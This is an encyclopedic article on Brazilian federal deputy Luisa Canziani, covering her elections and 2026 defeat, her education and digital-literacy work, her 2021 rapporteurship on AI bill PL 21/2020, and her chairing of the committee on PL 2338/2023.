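# Luisa Canziani: Brazilian federal deputy and legislator on digital policy

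## Her elections, parties and place in the Chamber, 2018 to 2026

Luisa Canziani is a Brazilian lawyer and politician from Londrina, a city in northern Paraná state. Since February 2019 she has represented Paraná in the Chamber of Deputies (Câmara dos Deputados), the lower house of Brazil's Congress. Voters elect its 513 members state by state for four-year terms. She matters to Brazilian AI law because she held a leading post on two successive bills to regulate AI. In 2021 she wrote the text of PL 21/2020, the first general AI bill that the Chamber passed. In 2025 she became chair of the committee studying its successor, PL 2338/2023, which came from the Senate. She lost her seat in the October 2026 election, and her term ends on 31 January 2027.

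### How a bill moves through the Chamber

A bill starts in the house of the deputy or senator who introduces it, then goes to the other house for review. The Chamber therefore considered PL 21/2020, a deputy's bill, first, and was the reviewing house for PL 2338/2023, which a senator introduced.

The president of the Chamber sends a bill to the standing committees that deal with its subject. If more than three of them would have to judge its merits, the Chamber sets up a special committee for that bill instead. The committee's chair then names a rapporteur (*relator*), a deputy who studies the bill and writes a report recommending that colleagues approve, reject or change it. A rapporteur who wants large changes can propose a substitute text (*substitutivo*), a full rewrite that deputies von in place of the original. Much of a rapporteur's influence comes from this power to rewrite nearly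 all of a bill, even though the bill keeps its number and original sponsor.

As chair, Canziani sets the calendar, calls the hearings and decides when the committee votes, but the rapporteur writes the text. Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025) reported that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba, would write the report on PL 2338/2023 and Canziani would manage the politics of the debate.

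A bill goes to a floor vote after the committee stage. Deputies can approve an urgency motion to bring it to the floor before the committees have finished with it. An ordinary bill passes with a majority of the votes cast if at least 257 deputies are present. If the reviewing house amends the bill, it returns to the house where it began, which can only accept or reject the amendments. The president of the republic then signs or vetoes the bill.

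### The 2018 election and the family seat

Canziani first ran for office in 2018, at 22, and won a seat in the Chamber for the Brazilian Labour Party (PTB) before finishing her law degree. Her father, Alex Canziani, represented Paraná in the Chamber for five consecutive terms, from 1999 to 2019. *Família Canziani* (Cruz and Mello, 2019), an article in a journal of Paraná studies, gives the fullest account of the succession and traces the family's political and business history. Alex Canziani was a city councillor and then deputy mayor of Londrina before entering the Chamber, and his vote rose at every federal election he won: 74,876 in 1998, 76,195 in 2002, 111,472 in 2006, 149,693 in 2010 and 187,475 in 2014. He took over the state branch of PTB in 2005. In 2018 he put his daughter forward for the Chamber and ran for the Senate himself, losing with 1.3 million votes.

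Cruz and Mello read this as a transfer of political capital from father to daughter. As evidence, they note that she won on her first attempt, when she was very young, and that she campaigned as Canziani, a surname they say does not appear on her birth certificate. They add that she ran on her father's platform of education, especially technical and vocational education, and in office joined committees in the fields where he had led. They also discuss the property registry that her great-grandfather opened in Londrina in 1941 and that has stayed in the family since, though that half of the article concerns her father and his relatives rather than anything she did.

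There is a good case that Canziani's family gave her a head start. Voters in 2018 chose a federal deputy and two senators on the same day, so her father's statewide campaign put the family name in front of the same voters she needed. However, the article is a family history and cannot separate the effect of the name from that of the campaign, or show how she would have done without either. It also ends in mid-2019, a few months into her first term, so it covers little of how she used her seat.

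Canziani was the youngest of the 594 deputies and senators who sat in the Congress of 2019, as Congresso em Foco's *Caçulas estreiam com voz ativa no novo Congresso* reported. Some reference works wrongly call her the youngest deputy in the history of the Chamber. MDWiki's *Luísa Canziani* cites a Paraná news site for that claim, but the site's headline calls her the youngest federal deputy in Brazil, which is a statement about 2018. Hugo Motta was younger when he first took his seat on 1 February 2011. He was 35 when the Chamber elected him its president exactly fourteen years later, according to Congresso em Foco's *Câmara elege a segunda Mesa Diretora mais jovem em 20 anos*, so he became a deputy at 21, the minimum age the constitution allows.

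By her second year, she was a busy member but not yet a prominent one. The Chamber's activity record, *Luisa Canziani*, lists 87 legislative proposals of her own, 390 roll-call votes and 14 floor speeches for 2020. She was present on 101 days and had one unexcused absence. She was rapporteur on only two proposals that year. She sat mostly on committees dealing with education, women's rights and technology.

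### From PTB to PSD to União

Canziani won re-election in October 2022, and the Chamber lists her as a full member, rather than a substitute, for 2023 to 2027. In that second term she sat for the Social Democratic Party (PSD), a large party of the centre and centre-right. She was still in the party in May 2025, when the committee on PL 2338/2023 was about to start work.

At the election of 4 October 2026 she stood for another party, União Brasil. She must have joined it by 4 April, because Brazilian law requires candidates to have belonged to their party for six months by election day. A federal deputy who leaves a party can lose the seat, because the law treats a mandate won by proportional vote as belonging partly to the party. Deputies may switch freely, however, during a short period before each general election, the *janela partidária* or party window. The electoral calendar of the regional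 court of Espírito Santo, TRE-ES's *Calendário eleitoral abril 2026*, sets out the rule for that year, and Correio Braziliense (2026) reported deputies using the last hours of the window on 3 April.

Lists from that spring, however, do not show her joining União. DIAP, which monitors Congress for trade unions, does not include her among the deputies who switched parties in its *104 parlamentares mudam de partido na janela partidária de 2026* (2026), last updated on 24 April. A membership list from the Chamber of Deputies still has her under PSD, although it already shows Kim Kataguiri of São Paulo and Lucas Redecker of Rio Grande do Sul under the parties they joined during the window. Most likely, she joined União in the final days and the Chamber registered the change late.

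Her reasons for moving are less clear. DIAP attributed the switching in general to re-election, with deputies choosing parties where they expected better campaign funding or closer ties to a strong candidate for governor or president. That may well explain her move, but DIAP did not count her among the deputies it was describing. Her move also went against the overall trend. União lost 24 deputies in the window and gained 12, the largest net loss of any party, while PSD had a net gain of three. Among Paraná's deputies, Paulo Litro also left PSD for União, and two more PSD members, Sargento Fahur and Reinhold Stephanes, went to the Liberal Party (PL) of the Bolsonaro family.

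### The 2026 result and the open list

On the night of 4 October 2026, with 99.72% of the ballots counted, *Veja os 30 deputados federais eleitos pelo Paraná* (Felipe, 2026) reported that Canziani was a little over 3,000 votes short of a seat and that the last places could still change hands. Later that evening, *Marcelo Belinati é o único candidato de Londrina a ser eleito* (Gonçalves, 2026) reported that she had lost and that Belinati, a former mayor, would be the only federal deputy from Londrina, which had four in the outgoing Chamber.

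To see what "3,000 votes short" means, one has to know how Brazil fills these seats. Each party, or federation of parties, presents a list of candidates without ranking them. A voter picks one candidate, or just a party, and either choice counts towards the total of the whole list. Officials then divide the valid votes in the state by the number of seats to get the electoral quotient. With the figures that Felipe gives for Paraná, this is

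6,231,066 ÷ 30 ≈ 207,702 votes per seat.

A list gets one seat for each full quotient in its total. The seats left over go out one at a time to the list with the highest average, which is its votes divided by the seats it already has plus one. Only when the number of seats for each list is settled do the candidates' own votes decide who sits in them, from the top down. (There is a floor as well: to take a seat in the first round of this sharing-out, a candidate needs a tenth of the quotient, here about 20,770 votes.)

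Only three candidates in Paraná passed the electoral quotient on their own votes. They were Jeffrey Chiquini and Guilherme Kilter of Novo, and Fahur of PL. The other 27 winners depended on their lists' combined votes. Chiquini and Kilter together had 694,368 votes, enough for three full quotients, so their surplus helped elect colleagues with far fewer votes.

Canziani's list was the joint one of União and the Progressistas (PP), two parties that run as a federation and count as a single party in the sharing-out. According to Band's *Direita radical lidera votação e renova bancada federal do Paraná* (2026), the federation won six seats. Felipe's figures show who took them:

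| Elected on the PP–União list | Party | Votes at 99.72% counted |
|---|---|---|
| Delegado Matheus Laiola | União | 113,580 |
| Ricardo Barros | PP | 93,939 |
| Paulo Litro | União | 88,489 |
| Toninho Wandscheer | PP | 87,704 |
| Tião Medeiros | PP | 85,757 |
| Marcelo Belinati | PP | 83,849 |

Canziani therefore had to overtake Belinati, who was from her own city and on her own list. By Gonçalves's count, about 70,000 of his votes came from Londrina. Diego Garcia, another sitting deputy from Londrina and also in União, competed for the same six places and lost too. Votes that Londrina gave to one of the three did not move the other two up the list. But Canziani would not necessarily have won a seat if Belinati had run on another list, because the federation would have lost his votes and might have won fewer seats.

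Felipe did not name the candidate he compared her with when he reported her gap. If it was Belinati, as the rules would suggest, she had roughly 80,000 votes. That is more than several winners on other lists received, among them Arilson Chiorato of the Workers' Party (PT), with 77,547, and Sergio Souza of the MDB, with 69,265. Such results are common under an open list. Late ballots could not have closed the gap in either case, since Belinati's total rose by 56 between Felipe's report and Gonçalves's.

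The wider swing in the state is another possible explanation. Fifteen of Paraná's 30 sitting deputies failed to win re-election, and the political scientist Luiz Domingos told Band that traditional names and the parties of the *centrão*, the broad non-ideological centre of Congress, had lost ground to candidates who campaigned on religion and family. Canziani, with a family seat and a career in centrist parties, fits his description of those who lost ground. But her federation elected as many deputies as any other list in Paraná, and the six who finished ahead of her on it included Barros and Belinati, both established politicians. The swing may have deprived the list of a seventh seat, but it does not explain why she finished seventh.

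Losing candidates on a list that wins seats become its alternates (*suplentes*), in order of votes, and Canziani will be one for the 2027 to 2031 term. If one of the federation's six deputies resigns, dies or takes leave to join a government, the next alternate steps in. Her place in that order depends on the final vote totals of the other losing candidates, including Garcia. Lenir de Assis, a Londrina councillor, entered the Chamber this way when Gleisi Hoffmann left to become a minister, Brasil de Fato reported. De Assis had won some 17,000 votes in the 2022 election and was the PT's second alternate.

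As an alternate of the União and PP federation, Canziani can fill only a vacancy on its list. In December 2026 Pedro Lupion, whom Paraná had just re-elected, agreed to run the state's agriculture and environment department under the incoming governor, Sergio Moro. But Lupion belongs to Republicanos, and his seat goes to Pastor Carlos Eduardo, according to TNOnline's *Saiba quem fica com a cadeira de Pedro Lupion na Câmara* (2026). Unless one of the federation's own six deputies gives up a seat, Canziani will be out of the Chamber from 1 February 2027, when the new deputies take office.

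## Her work on education, digital skills and technology

Canziani ran for office on her father's education platform, and most of her early committee work was on education. She also worked on technology, first as a member of committees on startups and virtual currencies and then, in 2023, as chair of the science and technology committee.

### Committees and the competitiveness front

In 2020, the year before her AI text, she was a full member of ten committees and groups, according to Câmara dos Deputados. Six of them dealt with education or young people:

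- the standing committee on education
- the special committee on Fundeb, the national school fund
- the special committee on the spending of federal universities and institutes
- an external committee that followed the work of the Ministry of Education
- an external committee on policy for early childhood
- the Parlamento Jovem Brasileiro, a programme in which secondary-school pupils act as deputies

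Three more dealt with technology: the special committees on virtual currencies and on startups, and a working group on bringing 5G to Brazil. The tenth was the committee on women's rights. She was also a stand-in member of the science and technology committee.

Three of the special committees Canziani sat on worked on measures that have since become law. One handled the proposal that became Constitutional Amendment 108, which made Fundeb permanent. Fundeb is the main source of money for Brazil's schools, and it pools state and municipal taxes and distributes them largely by number of pupils. It would have expired on 31 December 2020, as Congresso em Foco reported when the Chamber voted on the rules for the permanent fund that month. The startup bill became Complementary Law 182 of 2021, and the virtual currency bill became Law 14.478 of 2022. Canziani's own contribution to these laws is hard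 to determine because she was one of many committee members and other deputies were the rapporteurs.

Canziani held a more senior post as chair of the science and technology committee, in 2023 according to Congresso em Foco (2025). The committee's remit had just shrunk because the Chamber moved communications into a separate committee that year, according to *Olhar Político Março de 2023* (2023), a bulletin from ANFIP, an association of tax auditors.

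By May 2025 she was also secretary-general of the Frente Parlamentar pelo Brasil Competitivo, the parliamentary front for a competitive Brazil. A front is a cross-party group of deputies and senators who want to change the law in one area. It needs the signatures of a third of Congress to register but has no formal part in passing bills. Many members of Congress sign up to many fronts, so a place on the board means more than a signature. Congresso em Foco names no outside supporters of this front, but the most likely one is Movimento Brasil Competitivo, a business-backed non-profit with the same cause and nearly the same name.

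The front's theme fits what Canziani has said about technology. Before a science and technology committee hearing on Air Force projects, she argued that public-private cooperation "stimulates innovation" and creates skilled jobs, as quoted in Defesa Aérea & Naval's *Comissão discute contribuições da Força Aérea para o desenvolvimento tecnológico do País*.

### Who wrote the digital education law

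In the May 2025 interview, Congresso em Foco asked Canziani which ideas from her 2021 AI text might return in the new bill. She named digital literacy and digital education, which she said had later become a digital literacy policy, a law that Congress passed and that "we were able to present".

She did not name the law, but the best match is Law 14.533 of 11 January 2023, which created the National Digital Education Policy (Política Nacional de Educação Digital, or PNED). The law centres on digital literacy, and Congress finished work on it fifteen months after the Chamber passed her AI text.

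The dates do not support the rest of her account, however. The law began as PL 4513/2020, which Angela Amin, a deputy from Santa Catarina, filed in September 2020, a year before the Chamber voted on Canziani's AI text. Itabira Online quotes Amin justifying the bill on the grounds that digital technology was transforming every field, education most of all, and that the pandemic had made this plain. Israel Batista, a deputy from the Federal District, was the Chamber's rapporteur. Congresso em Foco's *Projeto de lei discute a criação de uma política nacional de educação* named him in that role while the bill was still before the Chamber.

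A weaker version of her claim could still be true, because senators rewrote the bill in December 2022 and could have added something from the AI text then. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 4513, de 2020*, a file on the bill's passage through the Senate, names Jean-Paul Prates and Esperidião Amin as the rapporteurs at that stage and does not mention Canziani. The idea was also available elsewhere. A Ministry of Education official told senators in 2025 that digital culture had been in the national curriculum since 2017. The AI text and the education law share a theme, but there is no good evidence that one came from the other.

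What Canziani certainly did was vote on the law's vetoes, and she took the side of the bill's authors each time.

### What the law requires, and the vetoes

Law 14.533 has four parts, called axes: digital inclusion for the public, digital education in schools, training for people of working age, and research into accessible technology. Under the schools axis, pupils should learn computational thinking (breaking a problem into steps that a machine could follow), how devices and the internet work, how to take part critically in digital culture, their rights over their personal data under the LGPD, and how technology can help people with disabilities.

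The law gives government the heavier duties. It amends Brazil's general education statute to guarantee every public school, college and university a high-speed internet connection suitable for teaching. It also requires public authorities to set "concrete and measurable" targets for each of the four parts, include digital education in their external assessments, and train teachers of every subject. The text published by the Presidência da República, *Lei nº 14.533, de 11 de janeiro de 2023* (2023), contains no targets of its own, no deadline for connecting schools and no penalty for failing to connect them. The inclusion part applies "within budgetary limits", and money is to come from public budgets, donations and two telecommunications funds, one of them only from 2025.

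President Lula vetoed three provisions when he signed the bill, and Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 32* gives his reasons:

| Vetoed provision | Reason for the veto | Outcome in Congress, 14 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital education becomes a component of the primary and secondary curriculum | New compulsory components need approval from the National Education Council and the minister | Overturned: 382 to 98 among deputies, 69 to 3 among senators |
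| Short, intensive computing courses get priority in Fies, the federal student loan scheme | Fies could already fund technology courses, and new priorities might strain its budget | Kept: 342 deputies to 138 |
| The legal definition of a book takes in digital texts and e-readers | Another bill already dealt with the question | Kept: 335 deputies to 144 |

The first veto removed the clause that would have had the most effect in the classroom. The government objected on procedural grounds, because the clause would have contradicted an existing rule in the same statute that leaves such additions to the Council and the minister.

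To overturn a veto, Congress needs an absolute majority in each house: 257 deputies and 41 senators. Canziani voted "no" on all three provisions, meaning to overturn the vetoes, according to the Senado Federal's *Veto Parcial nº 3, de 2023*. (For the book clause, this was the vote on its main paragraph.) On the curriculum, she was part of a majority with 125 votes to spare. On loans and books, she was in the minority, and because the deputies kept those vetoes, the senators did not vote on them. The restored curriculum clause became part of the law at the end of December 2023.

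### How far the law has been carried out

The curriculum clause has advanced furthest. Batista, who had left the Chamber and was now a member of the National Education Council, was rapporteur of the council's Resolution 2 of March 2025, which sets out how schools should teach digital education at each stage. The ministry's Anita Stefani explained at a hearing in August 2025 that schools had that year to adapt their curricula and were to teach the subject from 2026 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2025). Twenty-three states had signed up for the ministry's help with the change. The ministry had also added digital and media education to the free textbooks it supplies to secondary schools.

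Connections and equipment were well behind. Stefani told the senators that 60% of schools had internet they could use for teaching, and that the government had invested R$3 billion of the more than R$6 billion it planned to spend by the end of 2026. Felipe França, head of an association of internet companies, gave older figures showing that 89% of schools had some internet connection and 62% used it for teaching, but only 11% reached the target speed per pupil. Only 29% had devices for pupils, about one for every ten. The 60% and 62% may not measure quite the same thing, but they don't suggest rapid progress between 2023 and 2025.

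França said that fewer than 40% of teachers had received any training in computational thinking or digital literacy, and Batista spoke of a plan to train 300,000 by the end of 2026.

Much depends on the municipality, since Brazil's municipalities run many of its schools. Francisco Soeltl of Instituto Brasil Digital, a volunteer association, compared São José dos Campos, a city in São Paulo state, with Amin's state of Santa Catarina. In São José dos Campos, every school had fast internet and nearly every teacher had training. A survey made with the help of Santa Catarina's audit court found that more than 80% of the state's 295 municipalities had no digital education policy. Soeltl mainly blamed a lack of money and asked Congress to earmark funds for towns that had no money to spare.

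Batista himself told the senators that Brazil still had no single national plan for digital education and no committee to coordinate the ministries involved. This is a serious gap because the law leaves others to set its targets. Araujo (2025), in *Gestão educacional baseada em dados*, a master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, proposes a way to monitor the school part of the policy. Rodrigues and Alves (2026), in *Direito à educação e a política nacional de educação digital*, still described an "abyss" between the legislation and school practice.

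In *A lei enquanto um artefato tecnológico na discussão sobre a educação*, Rodrigues and Meneghetti criticize the law as part of a struggle over public education funds in which large private corporations have taken a leading role. The law does leave room for corporate involvement, since it allows private donations and agreements with private bodies. But it leaves those agreements to later regulation, so how much companies gain depends more on contracts and budgets than on the law itself.

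### The homeschooling bill

Canziani had far more say over PL 2401/2019, a federal government bill to allow homeschooling. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that parents could not homeschool their children unless Congress passed a law allowing it. President Bolsonaro's government made the bill one of its priorities for 2022. Canziani was the rapporteur, and the Chamber passed her substitute text on 18 May 2022, as Congresso em Foco's *Câmara vota urgência de PL sobre homeschooling* (2022) reported.

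Her version lets families homeschool under certain conditions. The most important is that the child must still enrol in a school, which monitors the child's progress. This makes homeschooling less independent than some supporters would like, and it does not address the objection that children should be in a classroom.

The bill still needed the Senate's approval, and its later progress there is unclear.

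As rapporteur of the homeschooling bill, Canziani wrote the text that the Chamber approved. That is better evidence of her influence than the 87 proposals under her name in 2020, since a deputy can file an ordinary bill without anyone else's support and most bills never come to a vote.

### The 2020 prize

In August 2020, halfway through her second year as a deputy, Canziani won the "defence of education" category of the Congresso em Foco prize, an annual award for members of Congress. Congresso em Foco, a news site, had created the category with Todos Pela Educação, an education advocacy organisation. Tabata Amaral of São Paulo came second and Batista third.

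The five jurors who chose the winner were the scientist Carlos Nobre; Carolina Venuto, president of Abrig, an association of government-relations professionals; Priscila Cruz, head of Todos Pela Educação; Viviane Ponte Sena of DIAP; and Edson Sardinha, executive editor of Congresso em Foco (Congresso em Foco, 2020). Members facing a criminal investigation or prosecution were ineligible. The jury's published criteria included attendance, participation in debates, proposals, skill at building agreement, use of public money and defence of democracy.

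These criteria describe a good legislator in general, and none of them measures an effect on schools. The prize is therefore evidence of her reputation among people who follow Congress closely, one of whom ran a leading education organisation. It doesn't reflect the homeschooling vote or her AI text, which both came later.

### From education to AI

In the comments Congresso em Foco reported after she won the prize, Canziani spoke of a fairer country and "the building of bridges" in politics, but did not mention technology. Her committee seats that year are better evidence of an early interest in it. Most were in education, but she was already working on startups and 5G. An AI bill was a natural next step after that mix of work, though her committee seats don't explain why she took it.

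The direct link between her education work and AI comes from her own account. In the 2025 interview, nearly four years after the Chamber passed her AI text, she recalled making a point of including digital education. She returned to digital literacy when asked about jobs. It was clearly a theme of hers by then, but she was looking back, and Amin had first proposed the law she cited as its result.

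## Rapporteur of the 2021 AI bill, PL 21/2020

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy from Ceará for the Democratic Labour Party (PDT), filed PL 21/2020 in February 2020. Canziani became its rapporteur and replaced his text with her own. The Chamber passed her version on 29 September 2021 by 413 votes to 15, but it never became law.

### From Bismarck's bill to the floor vote

Bismarck's bill had 16 articles. According to *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial*, a technical note by Salomão, Leme and colleagues from a research centre at Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), it began with definitions, aims and principles, followed by the rights of people with a stake in AI systems, the duties of those who build and run them, and guidelines for government. They add that when Bismarck filed it, no other country had a bill that went into detail on responsibility for AI. That changed in April 2021, when the European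 Commission proposed its AI Act, which would sort systems by risk, set duties for the high-risk ones and fine companies that broke the rules.

By mid-2021 the Chamber had approved an urgency motion for the bill, and Canziani was its rapporteur in the science and technology committee. ABES, the association of Brazilian software companies, reported that she had promised "a lot of dialogue" despite the urgency. Bruno Bioni, founder of the school and research association Data Privacy Brasil, spoke at a committee hearing, and the association afterwards sent in written proposals.

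Canziani presented her substitute text on 28 September, and the deputies voted on it the next day. On the floor she said she had taken risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the OECD. She also warned that failing to pass the bill that day would inhibit investment. Congresso em Foco reported that the Workers' Party (PT) had asked for a postponement, but that Leo de Brito withdrew the request and committed the party to voting in favour. Only PSOL, a smaller left-wing party, voted against. Its deputy Talíria Petrone objected that the Chamber had held too few hearings.

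The deputies then rejected two amendments. One, from the PT, would have required an impact study, open to the public, before anyone developed a high-risk AI system. Accounts of the other differ. Congresso em Foco described it as a PT proposal to involve users in preventing discrimination by AI, while the law firm TozziniFreire's *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021) described it as a call for diversity measures in public administration. The 413 votes for the bill included votes from the PT, although the party had wanted a stricter law.

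### What her text contained

The final text, in the copy from Câmara dos Deputados (2023), has ten articles. Article 2 defines an AI system as one that pursues goals set by humans and can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its surroundings, making predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. Its examples of techniques follow an annex to the European proposal almost item for item, covering machine learning, systems based on logic or knowledge, and methods from statistics, search and optimisation. The article also excludes from the law automation that only follows preset parameters and cannot learn. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the examples, since many logic-based systems only follow preset parameters and cannot learn.

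The aims in Article 3 are mostly economic, such as competitiveness, productivity and a place for Brazil in global value chains, but they also include public welfare and the environment. Article 4 lists fifteen foundations for the use of AI, including human rights, data protection, free enterprise, "freedom of business models" and self-regulation through codes of conduct, which could count as a sign that a company complied with the law.

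Article 5 lists eight principles, several of them softly worded. Non-discrimination is defined as "mitigating the possibility" of discriminatory use, and the neutrality principle only recommends that companies look for and reduce unlawful bias. Another would have let developers train AI on copyrighted works as long as this did not affect the owner's normal use of them.

The most important part is Article 6, which governs how the state may regulate AI. Public authorities were to write specific rules only when "absolutely necessary" to secure compliance with existing law. Each sector's regulator would write its own rules, weighing the actual risk of a system against its benefits and against the risks of similar systems without AI. It would also have to hold a public consultation and analyse a rule's likely impact before adopting it. Under Article 8, these regulators would monitor risks and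 "establish rights, duties and responsibilities", following regulations from the federal government. Most of a company's obligations would therefore have come later, from regulators told to intervene as little as possible.

Future liability rules would by default be based on fault, so a company would pay for harm only if it had acted negligently or wrongly. Article 6 made an exception for consumers, whom a company would have to compensate regardless of fault, up to its own share in causing the harm. Public bodies and private providers of public services would also be liable for harm their agents caused. The bill set no fines or other penalties and created no authority to enforce it.

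The main differences from Bismarck's bill are these:

| Subject | Bismarck's original | Canziani's substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human goals | Must also be able to learn from its surroundings |
| Information for people | Clear and adequate information on the system's criteria and procedures | General criteria only, and only where there is a relevant risk to fundamental rights |
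| Impact reports | Federal, state and local governments could request them | Removed; in high-risk cases an authority could ask about safety measures |
| Liability | No clear rule | Fault by default, with exceptions for consumers and public services |
| Penalties | None | None |

She also removed the separate articles on rights and duties, along with references to labour rights and to reducing social and regional inequality. Her claim to have followed the European Union on risk is only partly right. A high-risk label in the European proposal brought fixed duties for the company, whereas her version treated risk mainly as a factor for a regulator to consider when deciding whether to act.

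Canziani later recalled making a point of including digital literacy, but the term appears in none of the ten articles. The nearest provisions, in Article 7, encourage training for a changing job market and new approaches to preparing teachers. Bismarck's bill already aimed to prepare people for changes in work.

### A wrongly refused loan

Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a woman's loan application because it has confused her record with that of someone who defaulted. What could she do if Canziani's text had become law?

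She would first need to know what kind of system the bank used. A model that learns from past loans would probably be covered, but a fixed scorecard, which adds up points for income and debts by preset rules, would not.

If the law applied, she could ask who operated the system, which would help if the bank had bought the score from another company. She could also ask for the general criteria the system used, provided she could show a relevant risk to her fundamental rights and the answer revealed no trade secrets. The bank might tell her that it looks at income, debts and payment history. It would not have to explain why it refused her in particular, which she would need to know to find the mistake. If she had applied through a chatbot, the bank would have to tell her that she was dealing with a machine, but that duty does not clearly cover a model that assesses an ordinary application form.

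Canziani's text gave an applicant refused by a bank no right to demand that a person review the decision. The applicant would have to turn to Article 20 of the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, which lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means and ask for the criteria and procedures behind them. Canziani's text called for "harmonisation" with the LGPD and did not repeal that right. But the bank could argue that the decision was not solely automated because an employee had approved the refusal.

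She would have a better chance of getting compensation. Brazilian courts treat people who borrow from banks as consumers, so she would not have to prove that the bank was at fault. She would still have to prove her loss, and if a credit bureau had supplied the wrong record, the bank could argue that its own share was small. A company borrowing to finance its business might not count as a consumer, and could then have to prove fault.

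The Central Bank, which regulates the bank, could ask the bank about its safety measures if it found the risk to be high, and could write rules for credit systems. The text gave the regulator no new power to fine the bank or make it reconsider the loan. In practice, the applicant would have to rely on the courts, the consumer protection agencies and the data protection authority, which she could already use without an AI law.

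### The objections, and which text they address

Two of the best-known critiques are about Bismarck's original bill and came out before Canziani presented her substitute, so not all of their points apply to her version.

In the FGV note, dated 16 August 2021, Salomão and colleagues welcomed the bill's ethical principles and argued that it would be binding law, not just a set of recommendations. But they objected that it had no penalties, unlike the European proposal, and that urgency was incompatible with the debate the subject needed. They pointed out that the European Commission had received 1,215 contributions before it published its proposal. They also wanted the bill to set duties that increased with risk, and to specify more clearly when a government could demand an impact report and what the report should contain.

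The researchers' objections to the missing penalties and the haste apply equally to Canziani's version, which the Chamber passed six weeks later. She removed impact reports, contrary to what the researchers wanted. She adopted the idea of managing risk, but not the specific duties they had in mind. Her preference for sector-specific rules matches another of their suggestions.

Data Privacy Brasil, also writing about the original bill, accepted that principles can guide a new field until lawmakers are ready to set more specific duties, but found this bill too dependent on them and too weak on enforcement. It also thought the bill's aims were too economic. It proposed adding a principle of precaution, which would require developers to adopt stronger safeguards as the threat to rights grew, and possibly to abandon a project. Canziani's text has a principle of "security and prevention" but none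 of precaution. It also drops the references to inequality and labour rights, so the complaint about economic bias applies more to her version than to the original.

The Institute for Research on Internet and Society (IRIS) examined the text that the Chamber had passed. Its submission to the Senate, *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022), approved of the open list of techniques and the exclusion of automation that cannot learn, but was much more critical of the rest. IRIS argued that a law that only asks companies to "mitigate" discriminatory use could leave them with no duty to prevent it, a serious gap when Brazilian police forces were rapidly adopting facial recognition that is biased against Black people. It also objected that the text banned no use of AI, however dangerous, and that voluntary codes without binding controls could discourage companies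 from complying.

Silva and colleagues also called the transparency rules a step back from the LGPD, and the applicant in the loan example would indeed get more from the older law. But the applicant would keep her rights under that law, so the practical loss would depend on how courts read the two laws together. Silva and colleagues also criticized the bill for not making clear which liability rule applied where. This seems overstated, because Article 6 deals separately with consumers and public services, but it is a fairer criticism for people harmed by a private company's system who are not its customers.

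### The case for a law of principles

Fifteen business groups signed ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial*, which defended Canziani's substitute of 28 September by name. The signatories included associations of software companies, internet firms, retailers and credit bureaus, as well as Movimento Brasil Competitivo, whose cause Canziani later took up in Congress.

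ABES and its co-signatories mainly argued that, because no country had yet settled how to regulate AI, Brazil should start with principles and add detail as regulators saw how people used the technology. They also pointed out that an AI system that looks for oil or helps to manage a farm may not use personal data, and that general bans written with privacy in mind could hold it back. They thought sector regulators would be better placed to judge each case. Finally, they argued that Brazil needed neither a new authority nor special penalties, because existing laws and institutions already protected people's rights and public money was scarce.

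The argument for sector regulators is good where a strong regulator exists. The Central Bank, for example, knows more about lending than a new AI agency would. The argument is less convincing for uses such as hiring, where no regulator has the same detailed oversight. The signatories' plan also depended on regulators filling in the details later, but the text they supported made this harder by allowing new rules only when absolutely necessary. The loan example partly supports their point about existing law, since the applicant's most useful rights come from the LGPD and consumer law, but it also raises the question of what the new law would have added for her.

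### Canziani's defence in 2025

In her May 2025 interview with Congresso em Foco, Canziani described the text as the product of "a moment of transition", before generative AI was part of the debate and before ChatGPT was popular. She said that she and her colleagues had wanted a law of principles to guide Brazil in taking the opportunities AI offered while keeping human beings at the centre. She also said that Brazil did not necessarily need new rules on liability, since the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code already covered many of the problems.

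This is consistent with a 2021 report in The Rio Times that she described the technology as dynamic and constantly evolving. She is also right about the dates. ChatGPT came out fourteen months after the vote, which explains why the text has nothing specific on generative AI. But the timing does not explain the missing penalties or the weak right to an explanation, because her critics were worried about discrimination and automated decisions, which were already familiar problems in 2021. The European proposal also predated ChatGPT, and it included duties and fines. The light approach was a policy choice, and her comments on liability suggest she still largely agreed with it.

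### How the Senate replaced it

The bill made little progress in the Senate at first. In November 2021 the parliamentary front for entrepreneurship wrote to senators asking them to approve it, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020*. On 3 February 2022 the Senate joined it to two bills by senators, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021, which were also short statements of principle.

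The Senate then set up a commission of jurists to draft a single text to replace all three. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. The commission held public hearings, including a Senate session on 13 May 2022 with a panel on civil liability. Its final report was added to the bill's file that December and fills about 900 pages of the Senate's official journal.

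By then the two sides had switched positions on the need for debate. ABES had supported the Chamber's text when it was about a day old, but in February 2023 it asked the Senate not to vote on the jurists' proposal before a broad public consultation.

The jurists had drafted a risk-based law, with rights for the people affected and penalties for companies. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, used most of their draft in his own bill, PL 2338/2023, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024). It had 45 articles, compared with ten in Canziani's. When the Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024, it shelved PL 21/2020.

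Starting a new bill also gave the Senate the final say over the text. If senators had put the jurists' draft into PL 21/2020, the Chamber could have rejected their changes and kept Canziani's text. With PL 2338/2023, the Senate decides whether to accept the Chamber's amendments.

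## Chair of the committee on the second AI bill, PL 2338/2023

The special committee that Canziani chaired on PL 2338/2023 finished its main round of hearings on schedule in September 2025. In late November 2026 the bill was still waiting for a vote.

### What the Senate passed

Senators bargained at length over their version of the bill. They proposed nearly 200 amendments, and their committee approved the bill without a roll call after the parties reached a deal, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

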